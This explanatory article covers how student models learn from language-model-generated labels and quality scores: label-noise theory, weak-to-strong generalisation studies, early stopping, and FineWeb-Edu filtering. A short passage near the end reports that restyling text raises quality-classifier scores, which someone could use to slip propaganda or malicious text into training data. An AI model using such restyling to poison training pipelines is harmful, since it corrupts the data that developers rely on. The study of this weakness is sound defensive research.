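Menon and colleagues prove that the ideal decision stays the same if the labeller's error rates in the two directions are equal at each $x$ and below 50%. The labeller may then be wrong more often on blurred photographs than on sharp ones. But a biased labeller errs mostly in one direction, so it does not meet this condition.

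Suppose a labeller underrates lecture transcripts because they read like forum posts. If 80% of the transcripts are good, and the labeller marks 60% of the good ones as bad and 5% of the bad ones as good, a transcript gets the label "good" with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.33$. The student therefore learns to reject transcripts when the best decision is to accept them, and it misclassifies 80% of them instead of 20%. If transcripts make up 3% of all pages, this adds 1.8 points to the student's overall error rate, which a developer could easily overlook. Adding a million more transcripts labelled by the same model would not correct the error, because it would only make the student's estimate of 33% more precise.

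In such a region the relative signal strength is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share $\epsilon$ of examples has little or no signal, no method that relies only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon$$

for $K$ classes, however large the dataset. With two classes and 3% of examples in such regions, the floor is 1.5 points. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar result: the worst-case floor is proportional to the average noise rate, and removing it takes either clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Both results describe the worst case, so a student in practice may do better.

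A labeller that always gives the same text the same label is an extreme case. If it marks every lecture transcript as bad, then $\rho_+(x) = 1$ and $\rho_-(x) = 0$ for transcripts, and the formula gives $\tilde\eta(x) = 0$ whatever the true value of $\eta(x)$. The labels contain no information about which transcripts are good. A student that fitted such a labeller perfectly would have the same error rate as the labeller, so it can only do better by disagreeing with some of the labels.

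Errors near the boundary between two classes are especially harmful because the true class probabilities there are already close to even. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* finds that accuracy can drop even at a low noise rate when the errors concentrate near the boundary. Language models seem to make errors of this kind. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares several kinds of noise and finds that language models mislabel examples as one of a few plausible classes, which makes their errors particularly hard to handle. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) finds that a language model's accuracy varies more from class to class than artificial noise at a similar rate would suggest, and that which classes it confuses depends on how they are related.

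### Do neural networks memorise the wrong labels?

For several years, research on label noise focused on a different danger, that networks would memorize the wrong labels. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that a large neural network can fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are random. In the same year Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the wrong labels later, so accuracy on correctly labelled test data rises and then falls, which made stopping training early the obvious remedy.

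More recent experiments show that a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the true pattern. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels and saw the same rise and fall. But after the peak, a simple classifier applied to the network's inner layers was usually more accurate than the network's own output. In many cases, they could improve the network without further training by editing the weights of its last layer.

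Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the networks learned the rule internally. Keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights brought test accuracy close to 100%. The networks also fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones, the reverse of what Arpit and colleagues had found. Liu and Lu saw the same order with images of handwritten digits, and link it to training in which every update uses the whole dataset. So the advice to stop early depends on the training method.

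The errors in these experiments were random, which limits how far they spread. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how strongly a network's predictions depended on the noisy labels after accounting for the true class. As training went on, this dependence grew for the training images but stayed near zero for new images with freshly drawn noisy labels. A network can memorise that a particular image of a 3 is labelled 8, but this doesn't help it predict which other 3s will be mislabelled.

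A student can learn a labelling model's systematic errors as a pattern and apply them to new examples. Because it doesn't need to memorise them, stopping training before memorisation begins offers little protection. Memorisation is probably also a smaller problem in the usual pipeline, where developers fine-tune a pre-trained student for three or four passes over the data, whereas Ketha and Ramaswamy trained for up to 500 passes and Liu and Lu for 200,000.

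### Students trained on labels from small language models

The most detailed evidence of harm from real model-generated labels comes from *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025). Lu and Smith trained separate RoBERTa classifiers on the same texts, labelled either by humans or by the 3-billion- or 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. Each prompt to Qwen2.5 included three examples. The four tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, sort products into four categories, decide whether party manifestos were about the past, present or future, and label tweets as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither. They used at most 5,000 training texts per task and trained each classifier five times.

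| Task | Measure | Human labels | 3B labels | 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| | Macro-F1 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| | Same prediction in all five runs | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | Accuracy | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| | Macro-F1 | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| | Same prediction in all five runs | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | Accuracy | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
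| | Macro-F1 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| | Same prediction in all five runs | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | Accuracy | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| | Macro-F1 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| | Same prediction in all five runs | 89% | 47% | 77% |

On film reviews, the source of the labels made little difference. On products, the classifier lost 30 points of accuracy when trained on the 3B model's labels and 3.5 points when trained on the 7B model's. On tweets, the 7B model's labels gave worse results than the 3B model's, so the larger labeller was not always better.

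For manifestos and tweets, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy, which suggests that the rarer classes suffered most. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labeller and its students did badly on those classes. They describe this as a mild form of model collapse, the gradual loss of rare cases when models train on the output of other models. The shifted cut-off is a simpler explanation. If a labeller misses a large share of a rare class, its student needs much stronger evidence before it predicts that class.

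Predictions from students trained on model labels also varied more between runs. For manifestos, only 30% of the test examples got the same prediction in all five runs with the 7B labels, compared with 82% with human labels. Lu and Smith conclude that a larger labeller doesn't reduce this instability, but their results are mixed, since on tweets the 7B labels gave much steadier predictions than the 3B ones. The entry for the 3B labels on manifestos also looks wrong, because accuracy was identical in all five runs even though half of the predictions changed.

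Random errors are one possible cause of such disagreement. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorised exactly the same random labels still disagree substantially on new images. Labels that bring $\tilde\eta$ close to an even split would have a similar effect, because small differences between runs then decide the prediction. Purely systematic errors should instead make the students agree on the same wrong answers. The disagreement therefore suggests that these small labellers also gave inconsistent labels to texts that looked alike to the student.

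The students trained on model labels stopped improving sooner as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this plateau by splitting the error into two parts. If $P$ is the true probability of each class given the text, $P_S$ the labeller's version and $\hat P$ what the student learns, then

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\big],$$

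where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first part is the labeller's own error, which more labels do not reduce. The second is the student's error in learning from a limited sample of the labels, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

The split explains the plateau well, but it is only approximate. In the exact version, the second part averages $\log(P_S/\hat P)$ over the true labels, and this average can be negative. The approximation replaces it with a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so it rules out a student that is more accurate than its labeller, although such students exist.

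Lu and Smith also tried two remedies with the 7B labeller, both of which replace some of its labels with human ones. The first replaces the most uncertain 5% or 25% of labels, as measured by the entropy of the labeller's class probabilities (highest when the classes are equally likely). The second prompts the labeller several times with different examples and replaces a label whenever the answers differ.

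| Task | Accuracy, 7B labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Inconsistent labels replaced | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Products | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Replacing uncertain labels did not improve accuracy on the three harder tasks, although macro-F1 rose somewhat for manifestos and tweets. This fits with systematic error, because a labeller can be confident about a mistake it always makes. Replacing inconsistent labels closed 68% to 84% of the accuracy gap on those tasks. It also made predictions roughly as stable as human labels did for products and manifestos, but not for tweets.

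These figures are more optimistic than Lu and Smith's introduction, which states that the two remedies recover only 60–75% of the gap and that neither stabilises the results. Lu and Smith also do not report how many labels the second remedy replaced. If the labeller's answers often disagreed, much of the improvement may come from using many more human labels.

### Students that match those trained on human labels

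Qwen2.5 3B and 7B are weak labellers by current standards, and studies with stronger ones find smaller gaps or none. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to label 11,451 tweets by whether they contained concrete information about a cyber threat. Choosing the labeller and producing the labels cost less than 70 cents. Four kinds of classifier trained on all of these labels reached F1 scores of 0.924 to 0.933, compared with 0.935 to 0.954 when trained on 1,497 human labels, a gap of 1.1 to 2.3 points for each classifier. With the same number of labels from each source, the gap was 2.9 to 3.3 points. Scores varied about as little between runs as they did with human labels, so the instability that Lu and Smith found did not reappear.

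The labeller's scores on 400 human-labelled tweets imply that its remaining errors were uneven, with about 6% of relevant tweets mislabelled and 16% of irrelevant ones. If those rates were the same for all kinds of tweet, the cut-off formula would predict that students call a tweet relevant when the probability that it is relevant exceeds about 44%, instead of 50%, and so wrongly mark more tweets as relevant. As predicted, precision (the share of tweets marked relevant that really are) fell in all four students, by between 1.5 and 6.1 points compared with training on human labels. Recall (the share of relevant tweets found) changed by less than two points.

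Adding the model labels to the human ones lowered the average F1 score of three of the four student classifiers, presumably because the model labels outnumbered the human ones by more than seven to one. The test was also fairly easy, because Kurniawan and colleagues had discarded every tweet on which their two annotators disagreed.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) reports similar results for matching company disclosures to accounting rules. Training on 4,930 pairs that three language models had unanimously accepted gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-approved pairs. Training on the model-accepted pairs gave better results on rules absent from training and slightly worse results on familiar ones. But the test included only 25 unfamiliar rules, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

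Some classifiers do better when trained on model labels than on human ones. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used leading language models, including GPT-5.5, to relabel SemCor, a standard human-labelled corpus for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. They then retrained three established classifiers without changing their design, and all three improved by several F1 points on test sets the language models had not relabelled. This is good evidence that the new labels were more accurate, because copying a language model's habits would not by itself raise a classifier's score on separate human labels.

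*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports the same ordering for a more subjective task, detecting distorted patterns of thought in text. In one configuration, training on language-model labels improved on the baseline by 33.1%, compared with 16.1% for human labels. The paper's explanation is that the model's labels were more consistent. But consistent labels are easier to learn even when they are wrong, and a test set labelled by the same model would count the classifier's copied errors as correct.

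None of these studies repeats Lu and Smith's four tasks with a stronger labeller, so they don't show how much of the original gap came from the labellers' size. The studies also differ in the difficulty of the task and the quality of the human labels. Philippov and colleagues improved on human labels in a task where expert lexicographers often disagree about the hardest cases, whereas Kurniawan and colleagues compared their labeller's output with labels that two specialists had agreed on.

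## When does a student model correct its labeller, and when does it copy the errors?

A student model can be more accurate than its labeller only if it disagrees with some of the labels, mostly wrong ones. This happens fairly often, even though ordinary training rewards agreement with every label.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known demonstration is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the person. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on true labels, served as a ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

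$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}}.$$

A PGR of 1 means that the student performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its labeller perfectly, errors included, would score 0.

A higher PGR (performance gap recovered) doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate student. In one experiment the labeller was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 42%. A less capable student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 58% because it reached only 63.7% with true labels.

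In the main experiments, with language models from the GPT-4 family, students beat their labellers in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 with a labeller at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that labeller and GPT-4 trained on true labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their labellers, but almost none of it with the smallest labellers. On reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%. *Trust Functions* (2026), which presents a way to learn when to trust a weak labeller, notes that later studies also found a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones.

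Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pre-trained model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only need to indicate which task it is. They also note that their students' pre-training text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made the gains artificially easy to achieve. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because the student's vision model was pre-trained without labels.

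### Inherited and filtered error

A simple case shows why a student can improve on its labels. Suppose the student predicts a score as a weighted sum of fixed features, fits the labels by least squares, and has as many labels as it needs. The labeller's scores are $g = f + e$, where $f$ is the true score and $e$ is the error. The error consists of a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can express with its features and a remainder $e_{\text{out}}$ that is uncorrelated with all of them.

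A labeller that sees each page's web address as well as its text might overrate pages from famous sites. A student that reads only the text can copy this bias only as far as the site can be identified from the text. If the labeller also overrates pages with formulas, and the student's features record formulas, the student copies that bias in full.

Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up. If the student can represent the true scores, least squares leads it to $f + e_{\text{in}}$, and the mean squared errors are

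$$\text{labeller: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

The student inherits the first part of the error and filters out the second. Three hypothetical labellers show how much this can matter:

| | Size of $e_{\text{in}}$ | Size of $e_{\text{out}}$ | Labeller's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
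| Labeller B | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Labeller C | 1 | 4 | 17 | 1 |

Labellers A and B are equally accurate, but B's student has nine times the error of A's.

If the student cannot fully represent the true scores, it has some error $A$ even when trained on true labels, and its total error becomes $A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$. It then beats its labeller only if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. A less expressive student filters out more of the labeller's error but also has a larger $A$. This matters for quality labels because the labeller is usually the larger model. The small regression models that Ali and colleagues ran on fixed embeddings are fairly close to the student in this calculation.

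Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive these formulas and show that the clean split depends on plain least squares. Other linear methods shrink their predictions towards zero, so a labeller's error can cancel the student's own. In the paper's example, the true score is 1 and the student predicts half the value of the labels. It predicts 0.5 when trained on correct labels, but predicts the true score when trained on labels of 2.

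The filtered part has a practical attraction, which is that developers can sometimes measure it without true labels. For a least-squares student, $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ equals the *misfit*, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labeller's, provided that the student can represent the truth. The misfit is 9 for labeller A and 1 for labeller B, which is how much each student improves on its labeller. Charikar and colleagues established this link in 2024. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the general form as

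$$\text{student's error} \le \text{labeller's error} - \text{misfit} + \varepsilon.$$

Earlier versions of this result assumed that averaging any two possible students gives another possible student, which is false for most neural classifiers. They often also assumed that some possible student is perfect. Xu and colleagues need neither assumption, and their result also covers the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers, but it holds only on average over the randomness in training both models. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is zero if the student matches the average of all the labellers that could have produced it. Averaging removes errors that differ between training runs, but not a bias that all of those labellers share. A developer cannot calculate $\varepsilon$ from the labeller's output, because $\varepsilon$ depends on how far the student is from the truth.

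### Labels with the same accuracy and different errors

Burns and colleagues directly tested how the structure of a labeller's errors affects the student. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The labellers could use only some of the features, whereas the students could use them all, so a student could reproduce any labeller exactly. The students barely improved on their labellers.

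The team then randomly flipped some of the true labels until their error rate matched that of the first set. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. In a third test, the team added random flips to the output of a labeller that the students could imitate. The students were roughly as accurate as this labeller had been before the flips, so they had corrected the random errors but copied the systematic ones.

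Another experiment used whole language models and put the labeller's answer in every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label, raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but to only 0.05 when the prompt contained the answer.

In the ordinary experiments the students copied some errors, because they agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right. If a labeller is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the labeller's mistake on at least 10% of examples. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did, even though a larger network has more capacity to represent them. Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning is short, so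 the result depends on what a student learns quickly as well as on what it could learn eventually.

### The most accurate labeller may not give the best student

Labeller C in the table has the largest error, but its student does as well as A's and much better than B's. A developer who chose the more accurate of B and C would get the worse student. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for mixtures of labellers: a student trained on the mixture with the most accurate labels can have arbitrarily many times the avoidable error of a student trained on the best mixture. In their construction, this ratio grows only as the better student's avoidable error approaches zero, so the absolute loss stays bounded.

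Unlabelled data cannot always reveal which labeller to use. In another of Li and Cai's examples, every item has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One labeller gives the score $2u + z + v$ and the other gives $-2u + z - v$. The true score is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in one possible world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in another. Working out the mean squared errors gives:

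| True score | Labeller 1 | Student of labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Student of labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

Without true labels, a developer would see the same items, labels and students in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data would help them work out which world applies. The misfit is 1 in all four cases, but in two of them the student improves on its labeller by 3, and in the other two it is worse by 1. The link between misfit and improvement fails here because the student cannot represent the true score. The best mixture gives labeller 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

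A fairly small number of trusted labels can be enough to choose the best mixture of labellers. The best mixture of $m$ labellers depends on at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, however many features the student has. The number of human labels needed therefore depends on the number of labellers, not on the size of the student.

These results hold for squared loss and for students that share one linear training method with fixed settings. They apply to regression on frozen features, but only approximately to fine-tuning a whole network. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a labeller's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. The experiments don't show how often real labellers make structured errors.

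*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides some evidence from real language models. It paired four labellers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and tested whether the similarity between labeller and student predicts the student's gain across 15 tasks. Li and Cai cite it as showing that the gain depends on both the labeller's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other. This would explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a labeller with 70% and reach 75%, since each model can be right where the other is wrong.

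### Stopping before the student copies the errors

When the student was much larger than the labeller, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy on true labels rise and then fall during training. The fall began well before the student had seen every example once, so the student must have been learning the labeller's errors as a general pattern rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping training at the peak raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak required true labels. On the language tasks, stopping when agreement with the labeller's labels was highest gave a PGR about 10 points lower.

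Stopping early can work because a model learns some patterns faster than others. In the simplest models, each pattern $i$ has its own learning speed $\psi_i$, and after training for a time $t$ the student has absorbed a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of that pattern as it appears in the labels. If the true signal has speed 1 and the labeller's error has speed 0.01, then at $t = 5$ the student has learned 99.3% of the signal and 4.9% of the error. With more time it learns nearly all of both. But if the error is the faster pattern, there is no good moment to stop. Burns and colleagues saw something close to this when they flipped the labels of the longest texts, an error that is easy to learn. Their students picked it up much sooner than they picked up a weak model's natural errors.

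Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much the student can gain in this way. The labeller and the student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. If training stops at the right time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the labeller's. For example, if the labeller's squared error is 1% of the size of the target, the student's is on the order of 0.01%. They also show that no stopping time can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and that a student trained indefinitely ends up with the labeller's error.

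The set-up favours the student. The labeller trains perfectly on unlimited true data, so its only weakness is that it has a limited number of neurons, while the student has infinitely many. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the target is a single smooth pattern. The result also relies on an approximation that matches simulations but which Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for these networks. When the target combines two patterns, the best stopping times for each can conflict. In one of their examples, the student's error is then proportional to the labeller's error raised to the power 5/3. In another, the labeller is too small to learn one of the patterns, and no stopping time reduces the student's error below the labeller's by more than a constant factor.

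In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in linear regression trained one example at a time. The student filters out noise left over from the labeller's training, so it approaches the best model the labeller could have become with more data. If that model is still wrong about some kind of page, the student cannot learn this from the labels. The same limit probably applies to a labeller with a biased seed set, because more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

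A student can sometimes learn to use a clue that its labeller cannot, if the labeller gets enough examples containing that clue right by using a different one. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial data in which some examples contain an easy clue to the class, some a hard clue, and some both. The labeller is a linear network that can learn only the easy clue, so it is right half the time on examples with only the hard one. It is nearly always right on examples with both, and the student, a two-layer network, learns the hard clue from these. Given enough data and stopped early, the student predicts the true class of every training example, including those the labeller got wrong.

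In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, 30% of examples had only the hard clue, and the labeller was 85% accurate, as expected. With 75 labelled examples the student stayed near that level, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000 it became almost perfect and then got worse as training continued, though they did not prove that this late decline must happen.

In a further test, on altered images of handwritten digits, the student gained an average of 2.4 points with 1,000 labels and 0.7 with 2,500. Accuracy varied by one to three points between runs, so this is only weak support. The proof requires examples with both clues to be common. It also helps that the labeller's errors on the hard clue go in both directions. A labeller that marked every such page as bad would give the student a more consistent error to copy.

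Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) train a labeller and a student with the same features and the same linear training rule until both fit their labels exactly. The student can still outperform the labeller, because with fewer labels than features it cannot reproduce the labeller completely. It needs enough labels to learn the signal, but few enough to avoid learning the labeller's noise. The width of this useful range depends on the noise and on how the data vary, and the range can consist of two separate intervals.

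Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory covers only linear models and networks with random features, but they point out that Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025 when training language models on one another's output. The student's advantage over its labeller shrank towards zero once the number of labelled examples passed a certain point. Generating more labels can therefore harm a student that is already better than its labeller.

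### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation links the label to a feature that usually accompanies it but does not determine it. In photographs, cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier may learn the background instead of the animal. The exceptions, such as cows on sand, form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when this group makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the labeller's training data and a share $\eta_u$ of the unlabelled data it then labels.

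In their theory, the student always beats the labeller if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, it can fail to do so even with unlimited labels. When the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, and both groups are equally common in the test data, the errors due to the spurious correlation are proportional to

$$\text{labeller: } (0.5 - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

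With $\eta_\ell = 0.4$ and $\eta_u = 0.1$, these are 0.01 and 0.09. If the two groups look different enough, this outweighs what the student gains by filtering out noise. A rough explanation is that the labeller is most reliable on the mixture of groups it was trained on, while the student learns the labeller's average behaviour on the unlabelled mixture. Developers who balance a seed set across types of page and then label the raw web would create such a mismatch.

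The theory assumes that the task is regression with normally distributed features and that both models could represent the true answer exactly. The labeller's errors therefore come from limited, noisy training data, not from an inability to learn the task. Liu and colleagues also tested the predictions on four image-classification datasets, with up to ten pairs of pre-trained vision models. They kept the models' features fixed and trained only the final layer. This is close to the theory's linear set-up, so the results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning a whole network.

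A larger minority share in the unlabelled data helped the student when the labeller had learned from balanced data, but balancing the unlabelled data made the student worse when the labeller had learned from very unbalanced data. The labeller was the same throughout each comparison, so the student's accuracy itself fell, not just its lead over the labeller. Adding minority examples is therefore not a safe remedy if a biased labeller will label them.

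As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the labels less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a mean of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. The method does not require identifying the minority group. When the labeller is biased and the unlabelled data is balanced, the method seems to help partly by discarding minority examples, which brings the mix of groups closer to that in the labeller's training data.

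## What happens when quality scores decide which data is kept?

A student model trained on wrong labels can still make predictions that differ from some of them. It can't depart from the labeller's scores in this way when they decide which examples enter the training set. A filter might reject a good lecture transcript, which the student is then never trained on, or accept a page of advertising, which a language model then learns to predict like any other page.

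Let $p(x)$ be the share of documents of kind $x$ in the raw data, and $a(x)$ the share of them that the filter accepts. The student then trains on the mix

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{A},$$

where $A$ is the share of all documents that the filter accepts. A filter that loses 30% of the good documents of every kind leaves the mix of good documents unchanged, so the main cost is a smaller dataset. Errors that follow the features change the mix. Suppose lecture transcripts make up 3% of the web, and the filter accepts 2% of them and 10% of everything else. Transcripts then make up only 0.6% of the kept data.

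### Strict thresholds favour overrated items

A document can get a high score because it is good or because the labeller overrated it, and among the highest scores both are usually true. Write the score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ the labeller's error, each with an average of zero. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, a document with score $s$ has an expected quality of

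$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half. A document that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. This labeller has no bias over the whole dataset, since its errors average zero. The bias comes from selecting documents by their scores. If both standard deviations are 1, the effect at different thresholds is:

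| Threshold | Share kept | Average score of kept documents | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 |

A stricter threshold still improves the data, but average quality rises only half as much as the average score. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 adds about 0.4 to the average quality and discards nearly four-fifths of the remaining documents.

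The effect is worse when the labeller scores some kinds of document less reliably than others. Suppose a second kind of document has the same spread of quality as the first, but the labeller's errors on it are half as large. At a threshold of 3, the filter accepts 1.7% of the first kind and under 0.4% of the second, although the accepted documents of the second kind are better on average (2.7 against 1.75). The documents that the labeller scores least reliably are therefore the most over-represented.

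Errors can also concentrate in a few documents. If 0.5% of the web consists of worthless pages that always score 3.5, they make up 6% of the data kept at a threshold of 2 and 23% at a threshold of 3.

### From Llama's ratings to FineWeb-Edu

Errors could enter FineWeb-Edu at three stages: Llama's ratings, the small regression model trained on them, and the threshold.

The first stage defined what "educational" means. *The FineWeb Datasets* explains that the prompt had Llama build up the score one criterion at a time. Llama was also to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts would not get the highest scores. A low score may therefore mean only that a page is too advanced.

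In the second stage, the regression model learned from pages in one of the 96 web snapshots and then scored the pages in all 96. It runs on an embedding model that reads at most 512 tokens, so a long page's score probably depends on its opening. Using regression helps, however, because a model fitted by least squares keeps its predictions close to the average when the evidence is weak. When it scores pages like those in its training sample at about 3, Llama's ratings of those pages should also average about 3. The regression model therefore adds little overrating, but it reproduces any overrating in Llama's labels.

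For the third stage, the developers tried several thresholds and chose 3, which best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with performance on other benchmarks. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from the same source, reports that lowering the threshold to 2 increases the dataset from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens.

The filter improved benchmark results. The developers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. ARC, where the gain was larger, is also closer to what the prompt had asked for.

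The filter also changed which topics and styles the data covered, favouring education, history and politics over business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the model trained on unfiltered data was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

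### Educational content or Wikipedia's style?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested directly whether style affects the scores. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project.

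| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results give 6% and attribute the higher figure to the Mixtral classifier. Either number is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the tokens. At a threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still accepted about 1% of the rewritten documents. In a separate test with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, rewriting raised the average score in every area.

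Some of the increase may reflect a real improvement in the text. A capable language model can make a messy page easier to learn from by reorganising it, even without adding information. The model may also change some of the content despite the instruction to preserve it. The experiment compares only the classifiers' scores, so it cannot distinguish real improvements from superficial ones. It shows that people who want to get propaganda or malicious text into training data could improve their chances by changing its presentation, a risk that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out.

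The 0.77-point gap between people's ratings and a language model's in the same study probably overstates the difference for ordinary pages. The rated documents were those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and they were sampled evenly across score levels, so high scores were far more common among them than on the web. High-scoring documents are the most likely to be overrated. Even a 0.77-point gap would do little harm if it were the same for every page, because FineWeb's developers chose their threshold by its results and could have compensated for the gap. The gap matters if it is larger for some kinds of page than for others.

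### The ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

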